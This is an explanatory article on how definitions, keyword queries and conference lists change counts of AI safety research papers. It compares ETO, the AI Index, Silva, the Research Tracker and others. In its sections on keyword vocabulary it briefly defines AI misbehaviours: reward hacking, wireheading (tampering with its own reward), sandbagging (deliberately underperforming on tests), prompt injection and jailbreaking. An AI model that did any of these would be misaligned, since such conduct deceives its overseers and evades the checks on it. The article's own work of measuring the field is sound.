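# How the Definition of AI Safety Research Changes Counts of the Field

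## What counts as an AI safety paper

AI safety is the field of research concerned with preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The field is young and has no journal of record, and the main paper repositories have no category for it, so nobody can look up how many AI safety papers exist. Several groups have tried to count them, and people cite their numbers in arguments about whether companies and governments devote enough resources to safety and what researchers should work on next. Measuring a field's size by counting the publications that meet a stated rule is usually called a bibliometric count.

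Two published counts of AI safety papers differ by a factor of roughly 200. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives one of the largest counts, about 45,000 articles for 2018 through 2023. The AI Safety Research Tracker, a 2026 project, used a language model to label every paper accepted since 2019 at three big machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The yearly figures in its write-up, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, add up to 215 papers for 2019 through 2023.

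ETO searched a database of hundreds of millions of articles and used a broad definition covering robustness, explainability, bias and similar work on any AI system. The Tracker searched about 22,700 accepted papers for those years and used a narrow definition limited to misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. The two results are much closer as shares. ETO found that safety made up about 2% of AI research, and the Tracker's figures come to just under 1% of accepted papers. So most of the 200-fold gap comes from how much each group searched. The remaining factor of two can't be attributed to the definition alone, because conference papers differ from the rest of the AI literature in other ways too.

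### The parts of a count

Anyone who counts a field this way has to settle on a corpus, an inclusion rule, a unit, a time window and a denominator.

The corpus is the collection of publications that the count searches. ETO uses its Merged Academic Corpus, a deduplicated database of over 280 million scholarly articles, and considers only those with English titles and abstracts. The Tracker uses 55,794 conference papers. Work outside the corpus isn't counted, however relevant it is. The Tracker says that workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts make up a large part of safety work, and that it misses all of them.

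The inclusion rule determines which items in the corpus belong to the field. It usually combines a written definition with a method for applying it to thousands of papers. The method may be a list of keywords, a language model that screens abstracts, or a classifier, which is a model trained to label each paper as inside or outside the field. ETO's figures, for example, come from a classifier that imitates how staff apply ETO's written definition. Two counts may disagree because their definitions differ, their methods differ, or both.

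The unit counted is usually an article, but one article can count toward several topics or countries. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of AI from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 1,521 papers on "responsible AI" for 2025, but its four subtopics sum to 1,756 because a paper on both privacy and fairness is counted under each. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of its public Research Almanac, counts an article for a country if at least one author works at an organization there, so a paper by co-authors at American and Chinese organizations counts for both countries.

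The choice of time window affects growth rates most. The Tracker found nine safety papers in 2019, so growth measured from that year starts from a very small base. Its latest year, 2026, covers only two of the three conferences.

Reporting safety research as a share of all AI research, rather than as a number of papers, can change how large the field looks or how fast it seems to be growing. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found 34 safety papers at ten AI conferences in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold rise. But the conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety's share rose about 13-fold. Semafor led its report on an earlier edition of ETO's count with the news that safety was only 2% of AI research, and acknowledged further down that the same body of work, 30,000 papers in five years, sounds like a lot.

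### Precision and recall

No method applies a definition perfectly. Precision and recall measure how well a method does. Precision is the share of the papers it counts that belong to the field, and recall is the share of the field's papers that it finds.

Take a corpus of 10,000 papers, 200 of which belong to the field. (That true share, here 2%, is the prevalence.) A keyword rule flags 250 papers. Someone reads them and finds that 150 belong and 100 don't. Precision is 150 out of 250, or 60%. Recall is 150 out of 200, or 75%. The published count would be 250, which is a quarter too high. In general:

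published count = true number × recall ÷ precision

A rule for identifying AI safety papers can give the correct total while misclassifying many papers. Suppose the field contains 200 papers and a rule flags 200, but only 150 of those are AI safety papers. The total is correct, but a quarter of the flagged papers don't belong and a quarter of the field is missing. A plausible total is therefore weak evidence that a rule works, and the list could still mislead anyone who used it to compare countries or topics.

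Precision is hard to achieve when only a small share of papers belong to the field. In the first example, the rule wrongly flagged 100 of the 9,800 papers outside the field, an error rate of about 1%. Even at that low rate, 40% of the list was wrong, because papers outside the field outnumber those inside it by 49 to 1.

There is also a tradeoff between precision and recall. A rule that flags only obvious cases misses other safety papers, but one broad enough to catch nearly all of them also lets in many irrelevant papers. Silva screened the papers twice to manage this tradeoff. The first pass kept doubtful papers because the second could remove a wrong inclusion but could not recover a paper already excluded. This left 3,172 safety candidates, of which the second pass confirmed 2,182.

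All of this assumes a definition of which papers belong, and the same list can have high precision under one definition and low precision under another.

### ETO's definition

ETO counts a paper as AI safety research if it focuses on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real conditions, "with minimal adverse side effects". The definition specifies real conditions because a system that did well on its test data may meet different data after release, different demands, or inputs designed to fool it. CSET's analysts tested the wording by using it to label articles themselves, and revised it over several rounds.

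Which papers count depends partly on how ETO interprets the terms in its definition. "Focused on" means that safety must be the main subject and the link to safe deployment must be direct, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article isn't enough. An article that gives a method for making a system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but one arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than its rivals, and that AI developers should therefore prefer it, probably wouldn't. Where developers haven't stated a system's "intended function", ETO assumes that they don't want outcomes a reasonable outsider would condemn, so a self-driving car that kills someone has failed at its function. "Side effects" includes only direct effects, which excludes research on how mass adoption of AI might eventually destabilize some governments.

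ETO then lists topics. It ordinarily includes work on:

- robustness, including adversarial inputs, shifts in the data and noise
- explainability
- reward specification, or how to give a system the right goal when that goal is hard to write down
- alignment with human values and intentions
- undesired bias in systems or in their data
- monitoring and control
- testing and verification in the settings where systems will run
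- interventions around the system, such as governance, training for users and developers, and human-computer interaction
- building a specific idea of fairness or ethics into a system
- systems that can work with humans or with other agents

It ordinarily excludes:

- arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean
- responsible production of inputs such as annotated data, unless it directly affects how the deployed system behaves
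- most privacy-preserving machine learning
- studies of AI research itself, including surveys of researchers and bibliometric analyses
- research agendas
- the use of AI on safety problems in other domains, such as crime prevention or network intrusion

ETO considers papers less likely to qualify if they base their argument on benchmark gains, mainly reframe a problem, or address public policy, but it does not exclude them outright. It leaves out unclear cases.

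ETO calls this definition "broad by design", and on topics it is. On types of paper it is fairly strict. The policy rule is also hard to square with the inclusion of governance interventions, and two careful annotators could easily split on a paper about, say, licensing rules for AI developers. (The exclusion of bibliometric analyses means that no study counting AI safety papers would itself enter ETO's count.)

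### The AI Index's responsible AI

Stanford HAI uses the category of responsible AI and does not try to define AI safety research. Responsible AI covers the practices and governance mechanisms meant to make AI systems safe, fair and beneficial, and to make them perform as intended. Safety is one of its fourteen dimensions.

The dimensions fall into three layers. The largest, on what a system should achieve, covers validity and reliability, privacy, data stewardship, fairness, transparency, explainability, human agency, environmental sustainability and factuality. Another, on controlling risks, covers security, safety and robustness. The last covers accountability and human oversight. Safety here means defining normal behavior, analyzing what happens outside those bounds, and managing the resulting risks to people, the environment, political systems and human rights. Stanford HAI's example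 is an industrial control system that falls back to manual operation when its readings become too abnormal. This description of safety doesn't explicitly include systems with goals of their own, the central worry under the narrow definition, but it is broad enough to cover them.

Stanford HAI reduces the framework to four subtopics for its paper count: privacy and data governance, fairness and bias, transparency and explainability, and security and safety. It searches by keyword among papers accepted at six conferences. The framework also includes environmental sustainability and factuality, but the count has no subtopic for either. Anyone who wants a figure for "AI safety" from the AI Index has to choose between the whole category, which had 1,521 papers in 2025, and security and safety alone, which had 641.

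### The narrow class in the 2026 counts

The two 2026 counts that use language models as labelers define safety much more narrowly. Silva defines it as research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment (a system pursuing goals its makers didn't intend), misuse and loss of control. The definition also covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and catastrophic risk generally. It follows research agendas from within the field and the safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish.

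Much of the narrowing comes from the other classes, since each paper gets exactly one label: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Silva keeps reliability separate so that routine gains in accuracy or robustness don't inflate the safety figure. The Tracker has nearly the same four classes and uses a seven-point rubric to score how central safety is to each safety paper.

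In Silva's study, the rules for borderline topics often depend on what kind of system a paper is about. Adversarial robustness counts as safety in papers on large language models and agents, but as reliability in papers on ordinary vision models. Interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, counts as safety if it yields general insight, even when the model is a toy. Work on explaining decisions to the people they affect counts as ethics. So does work on social bias in language models, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of frontier models.

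Even a narrow definition of AI safety includes work that isn't specific to catastrophic risk. Interpretability is the largest subdomain in both counts. In Silva's count, 28 papers (1.3% of the safety class) cover control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the class is technical work on language models that might help guard against catastrophe or more ordinary failures.

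The table sets the three approaches side by side. For the narrow class it follows Silva's rules.

| Topic | ETO | Responsible AI (Stanford HAI) | Narrow class (Silva) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | In | In, with transparency | Interpretability with general insight in; most other explanation work out |
| Adversarial robustness | In | Robustness is a dimension; nearest counted subtopic is security and safety | In for language models and agents; out for narrow vision models |
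| Bias | In | In | Out, unless the paper treats it as a frontier safety problem |
| Privacy-preserving methods | Mostly out | In | Out, though attacks that extract data from language models are in |
| Public policy | Less likely to count | Accountability and oversight are dimensions, with no counted subtopic | In if it concerns frontier risks |
| Research agendas | Out | No rule by type of paper; keywords decide | No rule by type of paper; the main subject decides |
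| Value alignment | In | No dimension of its own; keywords decide | In |

These definitions overlap, but the broader ones don't fully contain the narrower ones. The AI Index includes privacy-preserving methods, which the supposedly very broad ETO definition mostly leaves out. The narrow class can include policy papers on frontier risk that the ETO definition would often exclude. Multiplying one count by a constant therefore won't convert it into another.

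### Three papers under three definitions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 preprint by Dario Amodei and colleagues, did more than almost any other paper to set the field's technical agenda. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems as negative side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on the stated goal while missing its point), scalable oversight (supervising systems on tasks too hard or too numerous for people to check), safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift. Its subject fits ETO's definition very closely, but it is a research agenda, and ETO ordinarily excludes those. The AI Index count would not include it either, because that count begins in 2019 and covers only conference papers. A labeler using the narrow definition would probably accept it, though this is arguable because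 Amodei and colleagues wrote about harm from the "poor design of real-world AI systems", and not about highly capable systems in particular.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) treated the same paper as a landmark in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They made it one of their 11 seed papers, which they accepted in advance as belonging to the field, and then followed citations to find others.

A more ordinary case is a paper on training an image classifier to recognize road signs despite snow, glare or a few misleading stickers. ETO would include it as robustness research, though less readily if the paper's only argument for the method was a better benchmark score. It fits the AI Index's robustness dimension, so the Index counts it if one of the six conferences accepted it and it matches the keywords. Under the narrow definition, it is reliability research and doesn't count.

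The last example is a 2021 paper from NAACL, a computational linguistics conference. It found that detoxification, the practice of training language models to avoid offensive output, harms racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. ETO's definition covers the paper because it is about a safety measure with a harmful and biased side effect. The subject also fits the AI Index's fairness and bias category, but NAACL isn't one of the Index's six conferences. Silva's classification puts the paper under ethics. Silva objects to this sort of result, but uses the narrow definition because it determines which risks make companies act. Silva argues that the boundary between catastrophe and bias depends on "whose harm is at stake" and not on how severe the harm is.

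### The case for breadth

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, which counts research as AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from AI. They contrast it with a Catastrophic Conception, which confines the field to large-scale harm from future systems, and an Engineering Conception, which confines it to the methods of safety engineering. They ask which concept would be best to have, not which matches current usage, and judge each by whether it explains what the field's central research programs have in common and whether it helps to reduce harm.

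On the first point, they mainly argue that the technical problems are continuous across harms of different sizes. Most safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and work on robustness or interpretability is largely the same whatever the size of the harm it is meant to prevent. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because both were in its training text. They add that many catastrophic risks are "scaled up" versions of harms that researchers on social issues already study, such as damage to democratic processes.

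Under the Catastrophic Conception, work on today's systems counts only with the added premise that its lessons will carry over to future systems. Two papers might report similar experiments, and only one might state that premise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. It also causes errors in bibliometric counts, because the language models behind the 2026 counts are given only titles and abstracts, so their labels reflect the framing as well as the work. If authors begin to mention frontier risk more often because it has become fashionable or fundable, a narrow count will rise even if the experiments stay the same.

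The Safety Conception excludes most work on whether an automated decision is legitimate, or on justice for people a system has already harmed, because the purpose of that work is not to prevent harm. It includes privacy, economic harm and theoretical arguments about power-seeking machines, which fit badly with ETO's definition because that definition emphasizes deployed systems and direct effects.

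Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may shut out researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions. They want an "epistemically inclusive and pluralistic conception" that treats AI safety as the latest branch of a tradition that includes aviation, medicines and computer security. In support, they reviewed 383 papers and found a wide range of everyday concerns, the largest group being noise and outliers in data. Their search method weakens this evidence, because they looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a search for "robust" will find papers about noisy data. The review shows that a great deal of such work exists, but not that it belongs to AI safety, since they had already assumed that when they chose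 the search terms.

### The case for a narrow field

People who use the narrow definition tend to justify it by a specific fear, that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Harding and Kirk-Giannini collect several examples. The stated reason for the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, is that misaligned AI may be "the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, describes the concern as agents "much more intelligent than humans" whose goals conflict with ours. David Dalrymple and colleagues define the AI safety problem as the possibility that advanced systems "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently disempower it. By this definition, a paper on noisy labels in medical images is useful work but not AI safety research.

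The same argument applies to measurement. A total that includes papers on fairness in credit scoring and self-driving cars in the rain is little help to someone who wants to know how much effort goes into preventing loss of control, because it could double without a single new paper on that danger. ETO tells its users that those with longer-term concerns may find that its figures describe "a different body of research" from the one they have in mind. Another concern is safetywashing, which here means presenting ordinary gains in capability or reliability as progress on safety. A broad count has no way to exclude such papers, while a narrow one can exclude some of them if its labelers can see past an abstract's framing.

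Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the fear that a broadly defined field would neglect catastrophe. They say the field would stop giving work on catastrophe automatic priority. If that work is the best way to reduce harm, they argue, it will win on its merits, though they suspect it won't. Whether research funding follows merit in this way is an open question. If anything, their reply strengthens the case for counting the parts of the field separately, because a single total doesn't show whether one kind of harm gets too much attention. Someone could accept their broad concept of the field and still want a narrow count alongside separate counts of bias and privacy research.

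Silva says readers who prefer a broader definition can add the reliability class back to safety. The study also compares its labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had sorted papers from many of the same conferences using a broader idea of safety. Silva's first screen relabeled 1,882 of the papers they had classed as safety. It put 27% in safety and 31% in reliability and explainability, so merging the two classes raises the overlap to 58%. Another 10% went to ethics and 32% to general machine learning. Silva says the papers in this last group use the vocabulary of safety in another sense, as "conservative" reinforcement learning does. Roytburg and Miller had begun with a keyword search, which can't separate the senses, and the language model they used to check the matches did not filter these papers out.

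## Counting by keyword search

The simplest way to apply a definition to a large corpus is a keyword search. The analyst writes a query, a set of words and phrases joined by AND, OR and NOT, and the database returns every paper whose title, abstract or keywords match. A query takes little effort to run, and anyone with access to the same database can repeat it. But it matches words regardless of their meaning, and much of AI safety's vocabulary consists of ordinary words that have other uses in computing. The field's specialist terms also keep changing.

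### Building and testing a query

Most queries of this kind have one block of terms for AI and another for safety, and a paper has to match both. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used such a query for their review. Their AI block includes "artificial intelligence", "AGI" and "reinforcement learning". Their safety block is safe*, robust* and align*, where the asterisk allows any ending. A further block requires a word tied to some stage of a system's life, such as "design" or "deploy*". They ran the query in Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of scholarly publications, and got 2,666 papers. Following citations from their seed papers added 117. They then read through the results and kept 383 papers for the review, about one in seven.

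The AI terms in a search can also miss relevant papers. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) found that a search for "artificial intelligence" alone misses most of the AI articles in Web of Science. One reason is that many authors name only their method, such as "random forest", as *Exploring user needs in relation to algorithmically constructed classifications of publications* (2022) points out.

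Analysts usually search in rounds because they are unlikely to think of every synonym at the start. *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (2016) describes a typical procedure: search for key papers, collect their keywords, and search again with any synonyms found. The study left out "climate variability" because biologists and medical researchers also use the phrase. Its other search terms were assumed to catch the relevant papers.

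"Alignment" is an obvious problem in keyword searches for AI safety papers because biologists also align protein sequences and engineers align images. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, searched Scopus for phrases such as "value align*" and "human preference*" together with AI terms. They excluded papers that mentioned "protein sequence*", "genome*", "time-series" and a few other such terms, and kept only papers tagged as computer science. The search still returned mostly irrelevant papers. Of 535 results, 162 passed a check of the title and abstract, and 90 of those passed a check of the full text, though some of the later rejections were for other reasons, such as a paper not defining value alignment. The first round of reading also showed that virtue ethics and the social contract mattered to the topic, so they ran a second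 search on those terms and kept 31 of the 138 results.

Excluding terms can also remove relevant papers. A query for AI safety that excluded "genome*" would miss a paper on stopping language models from helping to design viruses if the paper's abstract mentioned genomes.

A query's precision is fairly easy to test by reading a random sample of its results. Recall is much harder to test because the missed papers are scattered through the rest of the corpus. In the earlier example of a 10,000-paper corpus, the rule missed 50 papers among the 9,750 it didn't flag. A random sample of 500 of those would contain only two or three missed papers on average, which is too few for a useful estimate. *Evaluating approaches to identifying research supporting the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals* (2022) describes a workaround in which analysts chose journals devoted to each subject and checked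 which of their articles the query had missed. This method probably overestimates recall, because articles in specialist journals tend to use the standard terms.

Results from other interdisciplinary fields suggest that moderate precision is normal. *Comparing Retrieval Strategies to Capture Interdisciplinary Scientific Research* (2025) searched for work that combines neuroscience and computer science. Of the strategies it tested, its two keyword strategies performed best, with hand-checked precision of 60% and 62%.

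### Papers that never use the labels

Reading the results removes irrelevant papers but doesn't recover relevant ones that the search missed. Safety papers can be hard to find by keyword because their abstracts often don't mention safety or danger. Silva found that 37% of the papers in the narrow safety class frame no harm. Many of these are interpretability papers, which may describe only what the researchers found inside a model. A search for words about risk and harm would miss a lot of them, and one that included "interpretability" would bring in thousands of papers on explaining credit decisions or medical images.

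Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh later judged that database searches alone would not give them an up-to-date picture of the field. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), they therefore collected papers by hand from the websites of 35 labs and from individual researchers, which added 1,397 papers to the original 383. This increase doesn't measure how many relevant papers the original query missed, because the new search ran to July 2025 instead of November 2023 and included preprints that the two indexes don't cover.

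### Eleven queries in 2020

An early attempt to measure the whole field shows how much depends on the wording of individual queries. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens*, divided AI safety into technical work, ethics and policy, and searched for eleven areas:

- AI ethics
- AI policy
- adversarial robustness
- explainability and interpretability
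- fairness
- value alignment
- reward hacking
- interruptibility (whether people can safely stop a system)
- safe exploration
- distributional shift
- privacy

They wrote separate queries for these areas and adjusted them in Scopus until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. Then they ran the same queries in Web of Science and Google Scholar. The 90% figure applies only to Scopus, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for Google Scholar, where they noted that quality "varies substantially".

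Some areas had no workable query. The study left out verifiability, for example, because the search results were too noisy or irrelevant to use. ETO's definition, by contrast, explicitly includes testing and verification. A keyword count can therefore miss part of a field because the terms used there are too common.

The queries that did work often did so by being restrictive, as these examples show.

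| Area | Query | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | ("value alignment" OR "alignment problem") AND "artificial" AND "ethics" | Keeps out protein alignment, but also technical alignment papers that never mention ethics |
| Distributional shift | "Artificial intelligence" AND "distributional shift" AND ("generalization" OR "safety") | Misses papers that only say "distribution shift" or "out-of-distribution" |
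| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" | Misses papers that only say "adversarial attacks" |
| Interpretability | ("interpretable" OR "interpretability") AND "artificial intelligence" | Catches almost any AI method that its authors call interpretable |

The last query's results may not fit a narrow definition of AI safety, despite its high precision. The journal with the most technical safety papers in the study was *Expert Systems with Applications*, with 249. Among the most common keywords were decision trees (1,017 articles), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738). These appear to be papers on established methods, valued for producing rules that people can read. They may well belong under a broad definition, but few are likely to concern misalignment or loss of control.

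Juric and colleagues plotted the areas as yearly curves without giving numerical totals, so different combinations can't be added up exactly. Their other figures do show which choices matter most. The four leading journals for technical safety published 885 of the papers, and the four leading journals for ethics published 97. Policy had too few papers for a meaningful ranking. Within technical safety, interpretability contributed the most growth. Leaving out policy would barely change the total, while leaving out interpretability would make the field much smaller and its growth slower. Adding the areas together also counts a paper twice if it matches two queries.

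The query for AI ethics includes "friendly AI", "superintelligence" combined with "risk", and "existential risk" combined with "AI". Leaving out ethics to get a narrower count would therefore exclude many of the papers that a narrow definition is meant to capture.

### Two keyword lists and a score

In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller wanted to know how often safety and ethics researchers work together, so they needed to find both groups' papers and tell them apart. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues for 2020 through 2025, and drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field. (Their appendix lists only 81 and 82 of these, respectively.) A paper went on to the next stage if it matched at least one keyword.

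The safety list includes specialist terms such as "corrigibility" and "power-seeking", but also "testing" and "validation", which can appear in almost any machine learning abstract. The ethics list includes "marginalization", which is also a statistical term for summing over the values of a variable.

To test the keyword lists, Roytburg and Miller labeled 225 papers by hand: 75 on safety, 75 on ethics and 75 on neither. The keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. Those rates are probably too high, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. The false positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. These can't apply to unrelated papers in general, because the two lists together matched only about 12% of the full corpus. Still, Roytburg and Miller added a second filter because the false positive rates were so high.

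That filter used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each matching paper's title and abstract whether its main contribution was to AI safety or AI ethics. This cut 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two annotators who checked 120 of the decisions agreed with the model on 91% and 94% of them. The share of matches kept varied widely by venue. The filter kept only 35% from the computational linguistics venues, where listed terms such as "hate speech" and "misinformation" often describe an ordinary text classification task. It kept 98% from ICLR but 53% from NeurIPS, and vocabulary can't easily explain that difference because the two conferences publish similar work.

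Roytburg and Miller then went back to the keywords to decide which field each remaining paper belonged to:

safety score = safety matches ÷ (safety matches + ethics matches)

Suppose an abstract contains "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its flaws), "jailbreaking" (getting a model past its restrictions), "guardrails" and "hate speech". It has three safety matches and one ethics match, so its score is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. Papers that score 1 count as pure safety, papers that score 0 count as pure ethics, and those in between count as mixed. If the abstract had contained "harmful text" instead of "hate speech", the paper would have counted as pure safety.

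The score measures the mix of words, not how much a paper contributes to either field. A single match is enough for a score of 1, so a study of bias in hiring software would count as pure safety if the only listed term in its abstract were "interpretability", even if the language model had included it as an ethics paper.

The final set has 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. This makes it possible to change the definition while holding the corpus, the years and the method fixed:

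| Papers counted | Total | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure safety | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| Pure safety and mixed | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| Safety, ethics and mixed | 6,442 | 6.3% |

Admitting ethics roughly doubles the count. That is a large effect, though small next to the 200-fold gap between ETO's total and the Tracker's.

The published version of *Mind the Gap!* counts 510 papers in 2020, 1,871 in 2024 and 1,275 in 2025. The 2025 total leaves out that year's NeurIPS and ICML proceedings, which weren't yet available, so the drop from 2024 doesn't mean that interest declined.

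### How changing vocabulary distorts growth

A query with mediocre recall can still measure growth well if its recall stays the same from year to year. If it finds 60% of the field's papers every year, the total will be too low but the growth rate will be right. The trouble is that researchers change their terms, and a fixed list of keywords fits some years better than others. If precision stays constant, then:

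measured growth = true growth × (recall in the later year ÷ recall in the earlier year)

Imagine a field that triples in size, from 100 papers in 2020 to 300 in 2025. An analyst who wrote a keyword list in 2020 might find 80% of the papers from that year but only 50% of those from 2025, because new terms had come into use. The count would go from 80 to 150, and the field would seem to have almost doubled. If the analyst wrote the list in 2025 instead, it might find 50% of the older papers and 80% of the newer ones. The count would then go from 50 to 240, nearly a fivefold rise.

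The two lists described above show this kind of change. The 2020 queries include "friendly AI" and "wireheading" (an older term for a system tampering with its own reward signal), neither of which is on Roytburg and Miller's printed list. That list includes "jailbreaking", "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model will read) and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test), which are all missing from the 2020 queries. It doesn't include "value alignment", which Juric and colleagues considered the most important long-term topic in the field, although that could be one of the terms the appendix leaves out.

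Research topics changed along with the vocabulary. In Silva's narrow count, work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The 2020 shares are uncertain because they rest on only 34 papers, but the change is large enough that a keyword list written in 2020 would probably miss much of what researchers worked on in 2025.

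"AI alignment" is a more complicated search term because its meaning changed as it spread. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces the phrase to around 2016, when researchers worried about highly advanced future systems began to use it. The worry is much older. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 about thinking machines taking control, but a search for "AI alignment" would show a field that appeared almost from nothing in the mid-2010s.

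Other researchers then began using the phrase for other purposes. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, described models as not aligned with their users if their output was untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Some researchers now use "aligning" a vision model to mean getting it to describe images accurately. Under a narrow definition of safety research, the phrase's early spread raised the recall of a keyword search, and its later broadening lowered the precision. Both changes make the field seem to have grown faster than it did.

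The same caution applies to estimates of when a field began. McKinlay and colleagues report that research on value alignment started in earnest around 2015, but they found most of their papers by searching for phrases like "value align*". They also cite a 2008 book on teaching machines right from wrong, though, and describe it as one of the earliest reviews of how to build human values into AI. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety*, found that about 82% of the publications in their Scopus search, which went back to 1995, dated from 2020 or later. The field certainly grew quickly in those years, but some of that concentration may reflect wider use of the name.

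Official bodies have begun to drop "safety" from their names. In November 2024 the United States government launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's member was then called the AI Safety Institute, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list it in 2026 under its new name, the UK AI Security Institute. If researchers also start to write "AI security" in their abstracts, a query for "AI safety" will show a decline even if they keep doing the same work. Adding "security" to the query would capture those papers, but also many on ordinary network security.

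An analyst could check for these distortions by measuring recall separately for each year's papers, then correct the growth rate with the formula above. Neither the 2020 study nor *Mind the Gap!* reports such a test, so it is unknown how much of the growth in either count comes from the choice of keywords.

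## Counting papers at selected conferences

Some analysts choose a short list of conferences in advance and count only the papers accepted there, rather than searching a huge index. This suits AI because machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at a few large annual conferences, not in journals. Two such counts seem to contradict each other. Stanford HAI's AI Index finds that responsible AI has stayed at about 8% of papers at the big machine learning conferences since 2019, while the AI Safety Research Tracker finds that safety's share at the same conferences has grown 25-fold.

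### What a list of conferences fixes

Conferences publish their full proceedings, so the analyst can count all the papers and report what share are about safety. Every paper has passed peer review, and anyone can rebuild the same corpus later. The analyst is also less likely to count a paper twice. Roytburg and Miller give this as one reason for leaving out preprints, since many authors post a paper online while they wait for a conference's decision.

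The count covers only papers that the conferences accept, so it misses journals, most workshops and all rejected papers. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. A rise in safety's share could mean that researchers are writing more about safety or that reviewers have become keener on it, and the count can't distinguish between the two.

After choosing the conferences, a researcher must still decide which papers to include. Roytburg and Miller's corpus has 52,604 papers from computational linguistics venues for 2020 through 2025, while Silva's has 14,605. Roytburg and Miller covered more of these venues and included workshops, demonstrations and a companion series called Findings. Silva included only the main tracks and left out those for datasets and benchmarks, which probably excluded some safety evaluations.

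Small specialist conferences can supply a large share of the papers in a count. The two best known are FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society). In Roytburg and Miller's study, these two and a small conference on secure machine learning supplied 1.6% of the corpus but 23% of the papers that passed both filters. Such conferences contribute much less to a narrow count. Silva found about a third of all ethics papers at three ethics conferences, but only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers there.

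### The AI Index count of responsible AI

Stanford HAI counts responsible AI papers at FAccT, AIES, ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI, a general AI conference. The total rose 4.6-fold, from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025, but the conferences themselves grew almost as fast. By the Tracker's figures, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, a 4.5-fold rise.

The subtopics grew at different rates:

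| Subtopic | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 162 | 276 | 521 | 641 |
| Fairness and bias | 57 | 212 | 408 | 462 |
| Transparency and explainability | 89 | 393 | 355 | 405 |
| Privacy and data governance | 39 | 213 | 186 | 248 |
| Sum of subtopics | 347 | 1,094 | 1,470 | 1,756 |
| Separate papers | 329 | 992 | 1,278 | 1,521 |

The 2025 subtopic counts add up to 235 more than the number of papers because a paper can belong to several subtopics. Between 79 and 235 papers have more than one of the four labels, depending on how many labels each has. The excess grew from 5% of the total in 2019 to 15% in 2025, so adding up the subtopics slightly overstates the growth of the field.

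Security and safety added the most papers in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes it as the largest and fastest-growing area. In percentage terms, however, privacy grew faster that year (33% against 23%). Since 2019, security and safety has grown fourfold, the slowest of the four areas, while fairness has grown eightfold.

### What the keywords catch

The appendix to Stanford HAI's report lists 62 search terms. The ones for security and safety are:

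- adversarial attack, adversarial learning, attacks, red teaming
- safety, security, security ethics, cybersecurity, ethical hacking
- AI incident, audits, vulnerability assessment, threat detection
- forensic analysis, fraud detection

The team used the conferences' websites to collect papers containing any of the terms. People then checked the papers matched by the most ambiguous words, such as "bias", and a language model checked the rest using their titles and abstracts. These checks can remove a paper that matched by accident, such as an ordinary one on credit card fraud, but they can't add a paper that contains none of the terms.

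The list has no term for alignment, jailbreaking, deception or reward hacking. Many papers on these subjects will match anyway because their abstracts mention "safety" or "attacks". But a paper on training a model from human feedback, or on a model that games its reward, could easily contain none of the listed words. "Robustness" is missing too, although it is a dimension of Stanford HAI's own framework.

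Some boundaries between subtopics are odd. "Audits" is a security term, while "audit" and "auditing" are transparency terms, so a paper's subtopic may depend on whether its author used the plural. "Causality" and "causal reasoning" also count toward transparency. Much causal research is unrelated to making AI systems understandable, so the total depends on how strictly the language model removed such papers.

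### A test at FAccT and AIES

FAccT and AIES are dedicated to responsible AI, so a good search should match nearly all of their papers. In 2025, the search matched 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% at AIES.
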